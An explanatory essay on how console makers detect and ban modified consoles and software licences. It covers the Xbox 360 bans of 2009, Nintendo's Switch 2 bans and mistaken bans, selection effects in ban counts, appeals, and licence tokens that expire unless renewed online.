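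Testing a modification costs more on a console than on a PC. Valve bans accounts, so a banned cheater needs a new account and another copy of the game, whereas someone testing Xbox 360 firmware needed another console after each ban. The cost of replacing consoles gives a console maker some protection even if it doesn't delay bans, though not much against a group that sells modifications and can treat a few consoles as a business expense.

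### What the delay costs

The violations continue while the maker waits. In the invented case, users join at a steady rate, so the average console has run pirated games for 13 weeks when the maker bans it. Across 26,000 consoles, that is 338,000 console-weeks of piracy.

Riot concedes that some players have to put up with a cheater during the delay, and it has worked to shorten it. Riot Games' *Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* reports that the number of games a cheater could play in *League of Legends* before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than ten, and describes most of the remaining delay as deliberate. Valve has gone further in *Counter-Strike 2*. According to the Valve Developer Community, a live version of Valve's system cancels the match as soon as it detects a cheater.

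Both companies wait days or a handful of games, far less than six months. A cheater spoils the match for the other players, who may stop playing. Piracy costs the publisher sales but doesn't usually affect other players, so a console maker could plausibly tolerate a longer delay. This argument is weaker around a big release, because the publisher sells many of its copies in the first few weeks and a ban months later doesn't recover the sales lost to piracy.

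The delay can also shift the penalty to a later buyer. If an owner modifies a console in June and sells it in September, a ban in November falls on the buyer. BBC's *Gamers warned over used consoles* reported Microsoft's position that "the purchaser assumes the risk for any previous modifications".

### Whether Microsoft waited

Microsoft has not said publicly that it held evidence back in 2009, so its motives have to be inferred. The timing fits a deliberate delay reasonably well. MCV cited *The Guardian*'s claim that Microsoft carried out a sweep every November, and there had been bans in November 2008 too. If Microsoft did act on a yearly schedule, it must have held some evidence for months. But two Novembers are weak evidence of an annual schedule, and Microsoft had also banned consoles in 2007 and around the *Halo* release.

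According to MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009), the law firm Abington IP accused Microsoft of having "conveniently" timed the bans to coincide with *Modern Warfare 2*, less than two months after *Halo 3: ODST*. On this view, Microsoft let owners of modified consoles pay for the big games and their subscriptions before banning them. *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans* (Alexander, 2009) reported that the firm was looking for clients for a possible class action, so it had a reason to interpret the timing in the worst light. The theory also fits badly with Kotaku's report that the bans came before the release, when many of those owners had yet to buy the game. GamesBeat's reporter thought it more likely that Microsoft was preparing for a surge in online play.

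A wave can also form without any delay between detection and ban. Suppose Microsoft finished a new check in early November and sent it to every console that connected. It would have detected years' worth of altered drives within days, so the bans would have arrived together even if it had banned each console immediately. A popular online game would have concentrated the bans further by bringing more of those consoles online in the same week. Hryb's remark that Microsoft was "actively banning consoles" sounds more like continuous enforcement than bans held back for one date. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know when Microsoft first detected each console, but Microsoft has published only the warnings and the vague percentage.

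## How owners of modified consoles stayed offline, and what it cost them

Microsoft could only ban modified consoles that connected to Xbox Live, and some owners planned for this before modifying a console. In the comments under Techdirt's *UK Again Says That Mod Chipping Isn't Legal* (2009), one reader wrote that he had modified his first Xbox knowing it would never go on Xbox Live again, but had left his Xbox 360 unmodified because he played online with it. Another reader suggested buying a cheap second 360 to modify and keeping the unmodified one for online play.

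### What each response hides

An owner's simplest response is to keep the modified console offline. To the maker, it then looks like a console that nobody is using, even if an earlier check-in shows when it was last online.

Disconnecting only while playing a copied game may hide much less. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* repeated a claim from the 2008 bans that people were still blocked after starting a copied game with the network cable unplugged. A Techdirt commenter had heard that an Xbox update had recorded the use of modified hardware for months, including offline use. Neither gave technical evidence, though a console could store such a record until its next check-in.

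An owner with two consoles can use one online and the other for copied games. The online console is unmodified, so even perfect attestation would find nothing wrong with it. The maker might notice that the owner buys few games, but many honest customers also buy few. The risk comes from whatever the owner moves between the two consoles. *Banned XBox360 Hard Drive*, a 2009 user guide on an audio forum, warned that a banned console would corrupt the player's profile if he used it to earn achievements (awards for progress in a game) from copied games.

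Some owners refuse updates to keep their modification working and to avoid new checks. They may also fear that an update will break the console. Nintendo's console agreement for the original Switch warns that a modified console may become "permanently unusable" after an update, and a Techdirt commenter mentioned reports of this happening to modified Wii consoles.

Running old software does little to hide a modified console that still connects, because the maker can see the version number. Such a console usually can't do much online either. Xbox Live required the latest system software, and Nintendo tells owners on its *Error Code* page for out-of-date games to update a game before using its online features. In practice, refusing updates mostly means staying offline. It can also prevent the owner from playing new games, since under Nintendo's agreement, playing games may itself require an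 update.

### The market in banned consoles

Owners who had already lost access to Xbox Live could sell their consoles. Two days after *Modern Warfare 2* came out, The Independent's *Xbox Live boots pirate videogame players* described auction and classified-ad sites as "rife" with modified consoles. Eddy (2009), in *Banned Xbox 360 Consoles Find Home on eBay, Craigslist*, found hundreds for sale in big American cities. Most Craigslist sellers wanted $150 to $200 for a console with games and controllers. On eBay, bids started as low as $10, and immediate-purchase prices started at about $70. Some sellers recommended the consoles for young children or for adults who didn't play online, and some buyers posted ads seeking banned consoles at a steep discount.

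A banned Xbox 360 was a good buy for someone who only wanted to play copied games. In most cases it presumably came with the modification already installed, and its new owner had no online access to lose. The bans therefore helped move modified consoles from people who wanted Xbox Live to people who didn't, and those consoles were unlikely to connect to Microsoft's servers again. The seller had to buy a new console to play online, as Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009) reported. One Techdirt commenter suspected that this was why Microsoft banned consoles and not accounts.

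Another commenter proposed buying banned consoles cheaply, restoring the original firmware and reselling them at a large profit. This would have failed, because restoring the firmware does not lift a console ban. A seller in London told the BBC that he informed potential buyers of the ban. A less honest seller could say nothing, and the buyer would find out when they first tried to connect.

Selling the console is also awkward for an owner who has never been caught. The marketplace Swappa advises buyers of a used Switch 2 not to pay until they have seen the seller connect it to Nintendo's online shop. An owner who has kept a modified console offline for years must then either let it check in or accept a lower price. But the check-in exposes him only if the console still holds some trace of what he did.

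### Why better detection can lead to fewer bans

A console maker sees a modified console only if its owner thinks online play is worth the risk of a ban, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how many people modify consoles.

Two invented owners, Carla and Dan, each value free copies at $100 a year and would lose $200 if banned at the end of the year. Carla values online play at $150 a year and Dan at $30. If the chance of a ban is 10%, its expected cost is $20, and both do best by modifying their consoles and connecting anyway.

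Now suppose the maker improves its checks, raising the chance of detection to 75% and the expected cost to $150. Carla would be left with $100 if she modified her console, whether or not she connected it. An unmodified console gives her $150 of online play, so she stops copying. Dan does best by giving up his $30 of online play and keeping the copies. The maker's records show one fewer modified console online for each owner, even though only Carla has stopped copying.

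The consoles that a maker catches therefore belong disproportionately to people who care a lot about online play or who underestimate the risk. Raz, a banned player interviewed in BBC's *Xbox user* at the launch of *Modern Warfare 2*, said the Xbox was "just about playing online" for him. Someone who modified a 360 to play alone had much less reason to connect that week.

### What a ban removed in 2009 and what it removes now

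A banned Xbox 360 lost access to Xbox Live but, as Game Developer reported at the time, could still play copied discs. The console kept its main use because the game was on the disc, but it lost some other offline functions. According to the user guide on the audio forum, it could no longer install games on its hard drive or work as an extender for Windows Media Center, Microsoft's home-entertainment software. The guide's writer said that people were still discovering what else no longer worked.

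A Switch 2 ban blocks more features. Brecher (2025), in *Caution when buying a used Nintendo Switch 2*, writes that owners lose online multiplayer, the eShop (Nintendo's online shop), game updates, extra downloadable content, the Switch Online subscription and the use of Game-Key Cards. A Game-Key Card looks like an ordinary game card, but the owner has to download the game before playing. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* adds that owners can't download past purchases again. Swappa's list also includes cloud saves and the transfer of saved games to another console.

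Reports disagree about whether a banned console can still play games already downloaded to it. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* says that these games still work offline unless the owner factory-resets the console, which removes access to them without lifting the ban. KOCPC's *Many Nintendo Switch 2 consoles suddenly banned!* (2026), which credits the games site IGN, says that a banned console can neither download nor play digital games. BGR's account is probably more reliable on installed games because it draws on a YouTuber's test of a banned console. It is also unclear whether banned consoles can receive system updates. KOCPC says they cannot, while Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 consoles* suggests that bans generally don't block updates but could not confirm this.

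In 2009, an Xbox 360 owner who played alone could use discs and never need Microsoft's servers, but a Switch 2 owner who plays alone still needs Nintendo's servers to install a game from a Game-Key Card or replace one he has deleted. He therefore loses much more by staying offline.

This could change Dan's decision even if detection doesn't improve. If he needs a connection to install the games he wants, being online might be worth $130 a year to him instead of $30. With the chance of a ban still at 75%, an unmodified console would be worth $130 to him, compared with $100 for offline copies, so he would stop copying too.

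Losing access to the eShop matters little to someone who copies all their games, because they weren't going to buy from it and can replace a download the server refuses with a pirated copy. The owner with the most to lose has paid for a large library of downloads and copies only a few games. In June 2025, however, even a committed pirate had limited replacements, because the MIG cartridge let Switch 2 owners play copies of original Switch games but not Switch 2 games.

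### The user agreement of May 2025

A month before the Switch 2 went on sale, Nintendo claimed the right to go beyond online bans and permanently disable, or "brick", consoles. Totilo (2025), in *Nintendo warns it may brick Switch systems*, was the first to report the change, one of roughly 100 edits to the Nintendo Account User Agreement. The previous clause, in force since 2021, prohibited copying, modifying or reverse-engineering Nintendo's account services, but the passage Totilo quotes contained no penalty. The new clause also prohibits circumvention and unauthorised copies, and lets Nintendo respond by making the account services, the console or both permanently unusable, wholly or partly. The changes took effect on 7 May, according to 80 Level's *Nintendo Updated Policies So That They Can Permanently Disable A Switch Device*.

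The older warning covered what a software update might do to a modified console, while the 2025 clause covers a deliberate act by Nintendo. The clause's form varied between countries. TechRadar's *Nintendo now says it can disable your Switch* found the British wording "less drastic", and heise online's *Nintendo Switch 2* found no explicit threat to disable the whole console in the terms for German users.

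Nintendo did not explain how it would disable a console. Morris (2025), in *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?*, pointed out that Nintendo's regular system updates could include code to look for unauthorised games. If Nintendo also disabled consoles through updates, the threat would mainly affect owners who connect to the internet, who already risk an online ban. It would do little to deter owners who never update their consoles.

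The bans that owners reported in June 2025 were online bans. Parreno (2025) stated in *Hacking Your Switch 2 Won’t Brick Your Console* that Nintendo was not bricking the consoles. TechRadar had suggested in May that the phrase "in part" might mean only cutting off online services, which is close to what happened.

Many accounts do not distinguish between the two penalties. Android Authority's *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (2025) used "bricked" for consoles that were banned from online services. Wilson's article for the Free Software Foundation, *New Nintendo DRM bans consoles, makes users beg for forgiveness* (2025), argued that Nintendo had already carried out its threat against many users. The foundation campaigns against DRM, and its complaint about lost downloads has some merit. But a console that still runs a complete game from a card is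 not bricked in the ordinary sense, and the reported bans are not evidence that Nintendo has used the stronger penalty.

### Whether offline piracy counts as a failure

Copying plainly continued. Microsoft's bans left copied discs playable, and owners sold some of the banned consoles cheaply to people who had no use for Xbox Live. Nintendo still calls piracy "a significant threat" to its business in its *Intellectual Property & Piracy FAQ*, but that page also defends its legal campaigns and covers counterfeit goods, so it provides little evidence of how well console bans work. When the 2025 agreement appeared, Kotaku predicted that the new threat would achieve nothing Nintendo hoped for, but this was an opinion published before any Switch 2 bans.

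The other reading is that pirates kept only part of the product. TorrentFreak argued in 2018 that being limited to single-player games is effectively a punishment, and doubted that Switch piracy would become as popular as piracy on earlier consoles. The Techdirt reader who left his 360 unmodified is a small example of the deterrent working. The reader who proposed a second console could keep both online play and copied games, but only by buying another machine.

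Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many people bought games they would otherwise have copied. Neither Microsoft nor Nintendo has published such a figure, and the number of bans can't answer the question because it leaves out people who gave up copying and those who went offline.

How much protection a ban gives probably also depends on the game. Raz had bought his console for online play, which a pirated copy of *Modern Warfare 2* no longer offered after a ban, so the ban protected much of that game's value. A long single-player adventure loses almost nothing offline, so the same ban protects its publisher far less.

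## Devices never caught and devices banned by mistake

A maker's count of bans leaves out every modified console whose owner kept it offline, and a little arithmetic shows how large that gap can be. Let N be the number of modified consoles, r the share of them that reconnect to the maker's servers, and d the share of those reconnecting consoles that the servers recognise as modified. If the maker bans every console it recognises and no others, the number of bans is:

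B = N × r × d

Suppose d is 0.9 and B is 600,000, a figure taken from the 2009 Xbox rumours only for illustration. N is B divided by r × d, so it depends heavily on r, which the maker doesn't know.

| | If 90% reconnect | If 30% reconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Modified consoles (N) | 741,000 | 2,222,000 |
| Connected and banned (B) | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Connected but missed | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| Never connected | 74,000 | 1,556,000 |

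In both cases the servers exchange messages with about 667,000 modified consoles and identify 600,000 of them as modified. The extra 1.5 million consoles in the right-hand column never connect, so the maker can't work out r from its server data. A regulator would face the same problem with AI chips that never report in.

The maker has a better chance of estimating d. It can modify some consoles itself, connect them and see how many the servers flag, though this only tests the modifications it knows about. It can also compare two detection methods. If one method flags 500,000 consoles, another flags 400,000, and 360,000 are on both lists, then the first method found 90% of the consoles the second one found, which suggests that its d is about 0.9. This estimate will be too high if some well-hidden modification evades both methods. Both lists also contain only consoles that connected.

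### Why a change in bans is hard to interpret

The value of r also changes as owners like Dan go offline to avoid a ban. Suppose there are a million modified consoles. At first the maker's checks are weak, so 90% of the consoles connect and the servers recognise 30% of those, which produces 270,000 bans. The maker then improves its checks until they recognise 90% of the modified consoles that connect. Owners hear about this, and only 20% of the next million modified consoles connect, which produces 180,000 bans. Bans have fallen by a third with no change in the amount of circumvention, so a company that used bans to measure piracy would wrongly conclude that piracy had fallen.

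Bans can also rise without more people modifying their consoles. If a new console needs a connection for more of its games, more owners of modified consoles will connect and be banned.

Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the owners in the maker's sample selected themselves by going online. It can mislead the maker about which modifications are most common, as well as how many consoles are modified. Suppose two modifications are each installed on half of all modified consoles. The first appeals to people who play online, and 80% of those consoles connect. The second appeals to people who play alone, and 10% connect. If the servers recognise both equally well, the first accounts for 89% of the bans. An engineer who ranked the two by ban count would wrongly conclude that the second was much less common.

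### Surveys, download counts and parts

Estimating N requires data from outside the maker's servers, such as surveys of players. In *How serious is piracy in the videogame industry?*, Fukugawa (2011) surveyed 9,970 Japanese game users in the summer of 2009 about two handheld consoles, Sony's PSP and Nintendo's DS. About 40% knew how to download and play pirated games, but only 5% of those people did so, which is 2% of the whole sample, or about 200 people.

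The true share was probably higher. Of the people who knew how to pirate games but refrained, 70% cited fear of punishment or their conscience. Many respondents evidently regarded piracy as wrong, so some who did it may not have admitted it. The sample was also unusual for a survey about handheld games, with an average age of 40 and only 2.4% students. As an invented example, if students made up a quarter of players and 10% of them pirated games, the share among all players would be just under 4%, almost double the survey's result.

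Download counts don't depend on anyone's honesty. Caoili (2010) reported an estimate of piracy losses for the same two handhelds by CESA, a Japanese games trade association, and a Tokyo University laboratory. They recorded downloads of the top 20 Japanese games at 114 piracy sites for 2004 to 2009 and used these to calculate a total for Japan. They then multiplied that total by four, because they took Japan to be a quarter of the world market, and arrived at a worldwide loss of ¥3.816 trillion, or $41.5 billion.

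Each step of the estimate adds uncertainty. The groups left out peer-to-peer sharing, so they thought the real figure could be much higher. But the United States accounted for the most visits to the sites they studied, and if they did not separate out foreign visitors, multiplying by four would have counted some of them twice. The results also varied widely between games. Siliconera's *Dissidia* reports 4.6 million downloads of *Phantasy Star Portable 2* and 4,358 of *Power Pros Portable 3*, the twelfth-best seller on the PSP.

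Fukugawa concluded that piracy was not prevalent, while CESA's figures suggest it was widespread. Both could be roughly right about what they measured, because a small group of people can download many games. But only a count of people, or preferably of consoles, helps estimate N.

The same problem affects a more recent count. In July 2025 the FBI announced that it had seized several piracy sites, in a statement that Nintendo Life reproduced in full. The most used download service on those sites had recorded 3.2 million downloads in three months. That would be 1.6 million users if each downloaded two games, or 160,000 if each downloaded twenty. Some of the sites' names refer to the PlayStation 4, so the total isn't only for Nintendo's consoles, and some users may have played the games on a PC with software that imitates a console. The FBI's estimated loss of $170 million works out at $53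 a download, close to the price of a new game, so the estimate treats nearly every download as a lost sale.

Estimates of losses in money are even harder to convert into numbers of consoles. Japan's economy ministry (METI) put the losses from online piracy of Japanese digital content at ¥5.7 trillion for 2025, about three times its 2022 figure, in *Results of the Survey on Losses from Online Piracy of Japan-Origin Content* (2026). The number of pirated copies per person had fallen, and the ministry attributed the rise in losses partly to exchange rates and prices and partly to a larger number of users.

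Many of the older figures on game piracy came from interested parties. Drachen, Bauer and Veitch (2011) complained that such information often came from industry organisations or the operators of file-sharing networks, and lacked objectivity and transparent methods.

Sales of modification parts would be closer to a count of devices, since someone who buys a modification chip usually intends to modify a console. But the companies that sell these parts have little reason to publish their sales, and rivals may sell copies. Some parts never get installed, and an owner can move a cartridge like the MIG from one console to another. Sales figures would also miss modifications that need no parts, such as the early altered firmware for Xbox 360 drives.

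None of these sources gives a trustworthy count of modified consoles, but comparing them can rule out some estimates. If a survey implied 400,000 modified consoles and the maker had already banned 600,000, the survey's estimate would be too low, provided the bans were correct. The most convincing evidence would come from inspecting a random sample of consoles by hand, including ones that had been offline for years. Neither Microsoft nor Nintendo has published anything like that.

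### The Switch 2 bans of September 2026

Some bans are mistaken. On 5 September 2026, Switch 2 owners in several countries began to see error 2124-4508, Nintendo's code for a permanent console ban. Many said they had never used a pirated game. Notebookcheck reported that one Japanese owner got the error two days after buying a console and games from Yodobashi Camera, a reputable electronics chain. TecnoAndroid's *Nintendo Switch 2 bloccata online* (2026) listed reports from the United States, Britain, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong, and found no common behaviour that would explain them.

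By 7 September many owners had their access back, often after simply restarting the console. The explanation came from Nintendo's support staff, who told one owner on a second call that there had been a server-side fault, according to GamesRadar+. Nintendo made no public statement at the time and seems not to have made one since. International Business Times' *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault* noted that the company had not said how many consoles the fault affected.

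A server error is a convincing explanation because it fits the variety of owners affected and how quickly the bans disappeared, but the evidence for it is what owners say support staff told them. It is also unclear what went wrong. Nintendo's systems may have wrongly added consoles to the ban list, or a server may have returned the wrong error code without changing the list.

A support agent at first made matters worse by telling the Yodobashi customer that illegal software was to blame. The agent was presumably reading the same faulty records that had caused the error, so the answer was not independent confirmation, though it must have sounded that way to the customer.

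Some of the bans reported that weekend may have been deliberate. Beebom's *Nintendo Switch 2 Owners Banned Due to “Server Error”* (2026) mentions a parent whose daughter's console showed a different code, 2181-4008. Support said the reason was "copying cartridges" and would not lift the ban over the phone. The same fault may have caused this ban, or Nintendo may have banned the console for an unrelated reason. Outsiders can't easily tell a justified ban from a mistaken one when thousands of players believe the system has failed.

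The number of affected consoles is unknown. Notebookcheck mentioned at least 150 posts on the Chinese social network RedNote, but most people who lose online access for a day probably don't post about it. While the bans were still in force, Libero's *Perché Nintendo sta bannando alcune utenze Switch 2 senza motivo* (2026) noted that owners would discover the problem only when they connected. Anyone who didn't go online that weekend may never have known, so mistaken bans are also hard to count when consoles stay offline.

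### The Windows failure of August 2007

Microsoft explained a similar failure much more fully. Its Windows Genuine Advantage program checked whether copies of Windows XP and Vista had a valid licence. On the afternoon of 24 August 2007, its servers began marking genuine copies as unlicensed. Computerworld's *Microsoft blames WGA meltdown on human error* (2007) calculated that the failure lasted 19 hours and 45 minutes. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) cited company data showing that it affected fewer than 12,000 systems worldwide.

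Microsoft's *So what happened?* blamed human error. Someone had sent unfinished code to the live servers, which did not yet have a related change to the encryption of product keys, so the servers rejected valid requests. Microsoft rolled back the code within half an hour. This fixed activation, when a customer first registers a copy of Windows, but not validation, the later check that the copy is genuine. Because Microsoft wasn't monitoring validation properly, it learned of the remaining problem from forum posts and calls to customer support.

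Microsoft had designed Windows to treat a copy as genuine if the computer couldn't reach the servers. But this time the servers were running and returned the wrong result, so the safeguard didn't apply.

The penalty was fairly mild. Windows turned off some features, including its Aero visual style and optional updates, and displayed a message that the copy was not genuine, but security updates continued. The accusation could still do harm. A software consultant in Germany commented under Microsoft's explanation that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key. He then spent two hours trying to solve the problem, and nobody he spoke to knew about the fault.

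After Microsoft repaired the servers, affected customers still had to visit its website and run the check again to fix their computers. Microsoft's *WGA service outage* (2006) warned that after an earlier fault, in autumn 2006, a computer could store the wrong result and keep using it for up to 90 days. Some Switch 2 owners, by contrast, got back online with a restart.

### A genuine cartridge with a copied certificate

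A ban can affect the wrong person even when the server works correctly. In July 2025 the Reddit user dmanthey reported buying four used Switch games through Facebook Marketplace and downloading updates for them on a Switch 2. The next day the console had no online access. TechRadar's *Nintendo's anti-piracy rules have got one Switch 2 owner's console banned* explains that the cartridges were genuine, but a previous owner had copied them before selling them.

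Nintendo's support staff asked for the marketplace listing and photographs of the cartridges, then lifted the ban. International Business Times says this took only hours. Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 owner after they played used Switch 1 games* attributes the ban to a duplicate identifier. If so, Nintendo correctly detected the duplicate but mistook the buyer for the person who had copied the card.

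A week later Tom's Hardware covered a similar case, in which a content creator's month-old Switch 2 had lost online access after a second-hand purchase. Other users told him that such bans were not uncommon. Better servers would not have prevented either ban. Nintendo could reduce the number of such bans by contacting both owners before banning anyone, but this would also warn the person who made the copy.

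### How rare cheating makes bans less reliable

Microsoft once gave a rough indication of how often its Windows check was wrong. Computerwoche reported in 2006 that Microsoft had checked 300 million copies of Windows XP and that about 60 million had failed. Microsoft said only a "fraction of a percent" of those 60 million had turned out to be genuine. If that fraction was half a percent, Microsoft would have wrongly accused 300,000 customers, even though 199 of every 200 copies that failed were not genuine.

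The check looked so reliable partly because unlicensed copies were so common. The same error rate would look much worse on a console that few people modify. In a hypothetical fleet of 20 million consoles, all of which connect, the maker detects 90% of the modified ones and wrongly bans 0.1% of the unmodified ones.

| Share modified | Modified consoles | Correct bans | False bans | Share of bans that are wrong |
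|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600,000 | 540,000 | 19,400 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 19,980 | 53% |

Both rows assume the same detection system. The number of false bans hardly changes between them, because almost all the consoles are honest in both cases, but the number of correct bans does. When only one console in a thousand is modified, correct bans are so few that a banned owner is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. To reduce the share of wrong bans to 5% in that fleet, the maker could wrongly ban only about one honest console in 21,000.

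The share of bans that are wrong rises when owners of modified consoles stay offline. If only 30% of modified consoles connect, while all the unmodified ones do, that share rises from 3.5% to 11% in the first row and from 53% to 79% in the second. A maker that scares pirates into staying offline will therefore have a higher proportion of honest customers among those it bans, unless it also reduces its errors.

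Nintendo's real false-ban rate is unknown. It probably varies a lot between checks, because a duplicated cartridge certificate could easily have an innocent explanation, while a forged ticket is unlikely to have one. Errors also come in bursts, so even a system with a low average rate might ban nobody wrongly for a year and then thousands of people in a weekend.

### What appeals and second checks can correct

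An appeal works best when the owner can produce the item in question. Dmanthey could provide photographs of the cartridges and the marketplace listing they came from. The photographs alone would have been weak evidence, because someone who had copied his own cartridges and kept them could send the same pictures. The listing was stronger evidence because it showed that the games had recently belonged to someone else.

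The Yodobashi customer was in a harder position. Receipts can show where a console and its games came from, but not that its owner never ran illegal software. To point out the mistake, an innocent owner would need to know what Nintendo thought it had detected, but Nintendo keeps its detection methods secret so that pirates can't evade them.

Many people never appeal a ban. If half of the 19,980 wrongly banned owners in the second row appealed, and the maker believed 80% of them, about 8,000 would regain access and 12,000 would not. The number of successful appeals is therefore a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, assuming that few guilty owners win an appeal.

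A second check before the ban can remove far more errors. Suppose the maker bans a console only if a separate test also flags it, and that test flags 90% of modified consoles and 1% of unmodified ones. In the second row, correct bans fall from 18,000 to 16,200, but false bans fall from 19,980 to about 200, so only 1.2% of the remaining bans are wrong. This is a good trade-off for the maker, and a delay between detection and ban leaves time for the second test.

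The calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. Two checks that use the same faulty database will often fail together, and then the second adds almost no evidence. Useful secondary evidence has to come from another source, such as a shop's sales record or a physical inspection of the console. The maker can also look for patterns across bans, since a sudden jump in bans among newly bought consoles, or among owners with long records of buying games, suggests a fault. The size of the jump is less informative, because a deliberate ban wave also produces a jump.

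Outsiders cannot judge some disputed bans. International Business Times describes a Switch 2 owner, Funaoe24, who said Nintendo had permanently banned his console and left him no way to restore it. Other users suspected, without direct evidence, that he had used a MIG cartridge. He could be an honest customer whose appeal failed or a pirate who lied, and Nintendo holds the records that might settle the matter.

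## Software licences that expire unless renewed online

A console ban has no effect on an owner who stays offline. Many software publishers try to solve this problem by issuing licences that let customers run a program for a limited time. To keep using the program, the customer has to check in online again before the licence expires.

### The licence cycle

The program first identifies the machine it is on. According to Microsoft's *Appendix A*, for some business licences Windows sends Microsoft the product key, the edition, the date and a hash of the hardware ID, a short code computed from the computer's identifying details.

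The server looks up the customer and, if the licence is valid, returns a licence token. This is a signed permission to run the program, usually only on the machine that requested it, with an expiry date. The signature prevents the owner from changing the date. Each time the program starts, it checks the signature, the machine and the date offline. When the token expires, or some time before, the program requests a new one and the server looks up the customer again.

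Microsoft's PlayReady, a DRM system for films and music, follows this pattern. Microsoft's *License and Policies* gives the example of a subscriber whose monthly payment is due on the 15th. If he starts a film on 2 November, his device gets a licence that expires at the start of 16 November, and the service issues another once he has paid. The licence includes the key that decrypts the film, so a device that never received a licence can't play the film. But a device that has received the key still holds it on 16 November, and only the device's own software stops it from playing the film.

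### Expiry as a stop and as a signal

Expiry can stop a program from running. This is local enforcement, and it fails in the same way as a console's signature check. If someone has altered the program to ignore the date, it will still run after its token expires.

Expiry can also give the maker a signal, because the server records when each token runs out and whether the device has requested a new one. This works even if the owner has altered the program to ignore its expiry date, since he can't add a renewal to the server's records. But the maker has to keep a list of devices and check for late renewals, and it learns nothing if the altered program keeps renewing as usual.

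A missing renewal also doesn't show why the licence wasn't renewed. The owner may have broken the check and disconnected, or may have sold the computer for scrap. Microsoft's *Guidelines for troubleshooting the Key Management Service (KMS)* lists several innocent causes in company networks, including a retired licence server, a blocked network port and a faulty address record. Sometimes the maker is at fault. On 20 June 2013 a change Microsoft made to its own network cut off every Xbox Live user, as Game Informer's *[UPDATE] PSA* (2013) reported.

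### How long a silent device goes unnoticed

Let T be the renewal interval, the longest time a token lasts, and let g be any grace period the maker allows after that before treating a device as late. A device that stops checking in just after renewing can go unnoticed for up to T + g, while one that stops just before its renewal is due goes unnoticed only for g. If devices stop at random moments, they go unnoticed for T/2 + g on average, or T/2 with no grace period.

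| Renewal interval (T) | Longest silence, no grace period | Average silence, no grace period | Longest silence, 30 days' grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 31 days |
| 14 days | 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 60 days |
| 180 days | 180 days | 90 days | 210 days |

All four intervals come from real products or plans. Microsoft once planned to have the Xbox One check in daily, Denuvo's protection for PC games has used 14-day tokens, Microsoft's Office programs allow 30 days, and Windows allows large organisations 180 days. The 210-day case is also real, because Windows used to add a 30-day grace period to the 180 days, according to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery*.

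The averages assume that a device renews its token only when it expires, but many renew earlier. Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation* explains that a Windows computer with a 180-day activation tries to renew every seven days, and that each success restarts the 180 days. A computer that disappears from the network therefore has between 173 and 180 days left before its activation expires, or about 176 on average rather than 90. But a server that checks for weekly contact could detect the missed renewal within a week. Early renewal thus lets a maker choose separately how long a disconnected device's token lasts and how soon the server can detect its absence.

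A shorter renewal deadline reveals circumvention sooner but causes more false alarms. A publisher might have 100,000 licensed computers, 50 of which no longer connect because their licence check has been circumvented. If 2% of the other computers go more than 30 days without connecting, a 30-day deadline produces a list of about 2,050 late renewals, and one in 41 is a case of circumvention. With a one-day deadline, weekends and holidays might put 30% of the other computers on the list. Only about one in 600 entries would then be a case of circumvention, and the publisher would need other evidence to find the 50 cases.

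### Why the device needs a clock it can trust

A device needs the correct date to detect that a token has expired. If the check is simple, the owner of an ordinary computer can keep using an expired token by setting the clock back. The server can still detect a late renewal because it uses its own clock.

Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* describes two remedies. A secure clock is tamper-resistant hardware that takes its time from an approved server. An anti-rollback clock can take its time from any source, but the device regularly checks that the clock has moved forward. A device with neither is not allowed to handle licences that expire.

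Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* also recommends putting a start date in each licence. If a rental runs from 1 to 15 May, a device with its clock set to April will not play it. This limits how far back a user can usefully set the clock, though setting it back to 2 May would still work.

It is harder to decide what a device should do when it loses the time altogether, for example because a battery has failed. If it stops working, an honest owner with a flat battery is locked out, but if it keeps working, anyone who can make it lose the time can avoid the expiry date. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* describes a compromise used in the company's older Windows Media system, in which the device estimated the time from the last trusted value and could keep playing for a set number of hours.

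PlayStation 5 games became unplayable when the battery behind the console's clock failed, according to The Shortcut's *Sony has addressed the PS5’s controversial Xbox One-like DRM feature* (2026). Sony fixed the fault with updates, but took several weeks to acknowledge it.

### The Xbox One plan of 2013

The shortest interval in the table comes from a design that Microsoft never released. On 6 June 2013, five months before the Xbox One went on sale, Microsoft (2013) announced that owners could play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or for one hour when playing their own games on someone else's. After that, games would stop until the console reconnected, though live television and film discs would still work.

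Microsoft said the console needed to check for updates and to find out whether the owner had bought, resold or given away any games. The ownership check followed from how the new licences worked. In *How Games Licensing Works on Xbox One* (2013), Microsoft promised that people could install a game from a disc and then play without it, on any Xbox One. Up to ten family members could share a library. Publishers could let owners trade in their discs at participating shops, or give a game once to a friend.

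Without check-ins, someone could easily have exploited these features by installing a game, selling the disc and continuing to play the installed copy. With a 24-hour limit, the seller and the buyer could both play for at most a day, but a 30-day limit would give the seller up to a month, which is long enough to finish most games.

Customers disliked the plan before they knew all the details. A business-school case by Roese and Meagher notes that an always-online version of the game *SimCity* had been a disaster earlier that year, and that Xbox head Don Mattrick made things worse with dismissive remarks. GameSpot's *Microsoft* reports that he recommended the older Xbox 360 to people without internet access, such as someone living on a submarine.

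On 19 June Microsoft (2013) withdrew the daily check. After connecting once to set up the console, owners would be able to play games from discs offline indefinitely. In exchange, the disc had to be in the drive, and Microsoft dropped its plans for sharing downloaded games. The disc again served as proof of ownership, because one disc can't be in two consoles at once. The Xbox Live failure came the next day.

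### Longer intervals in business software

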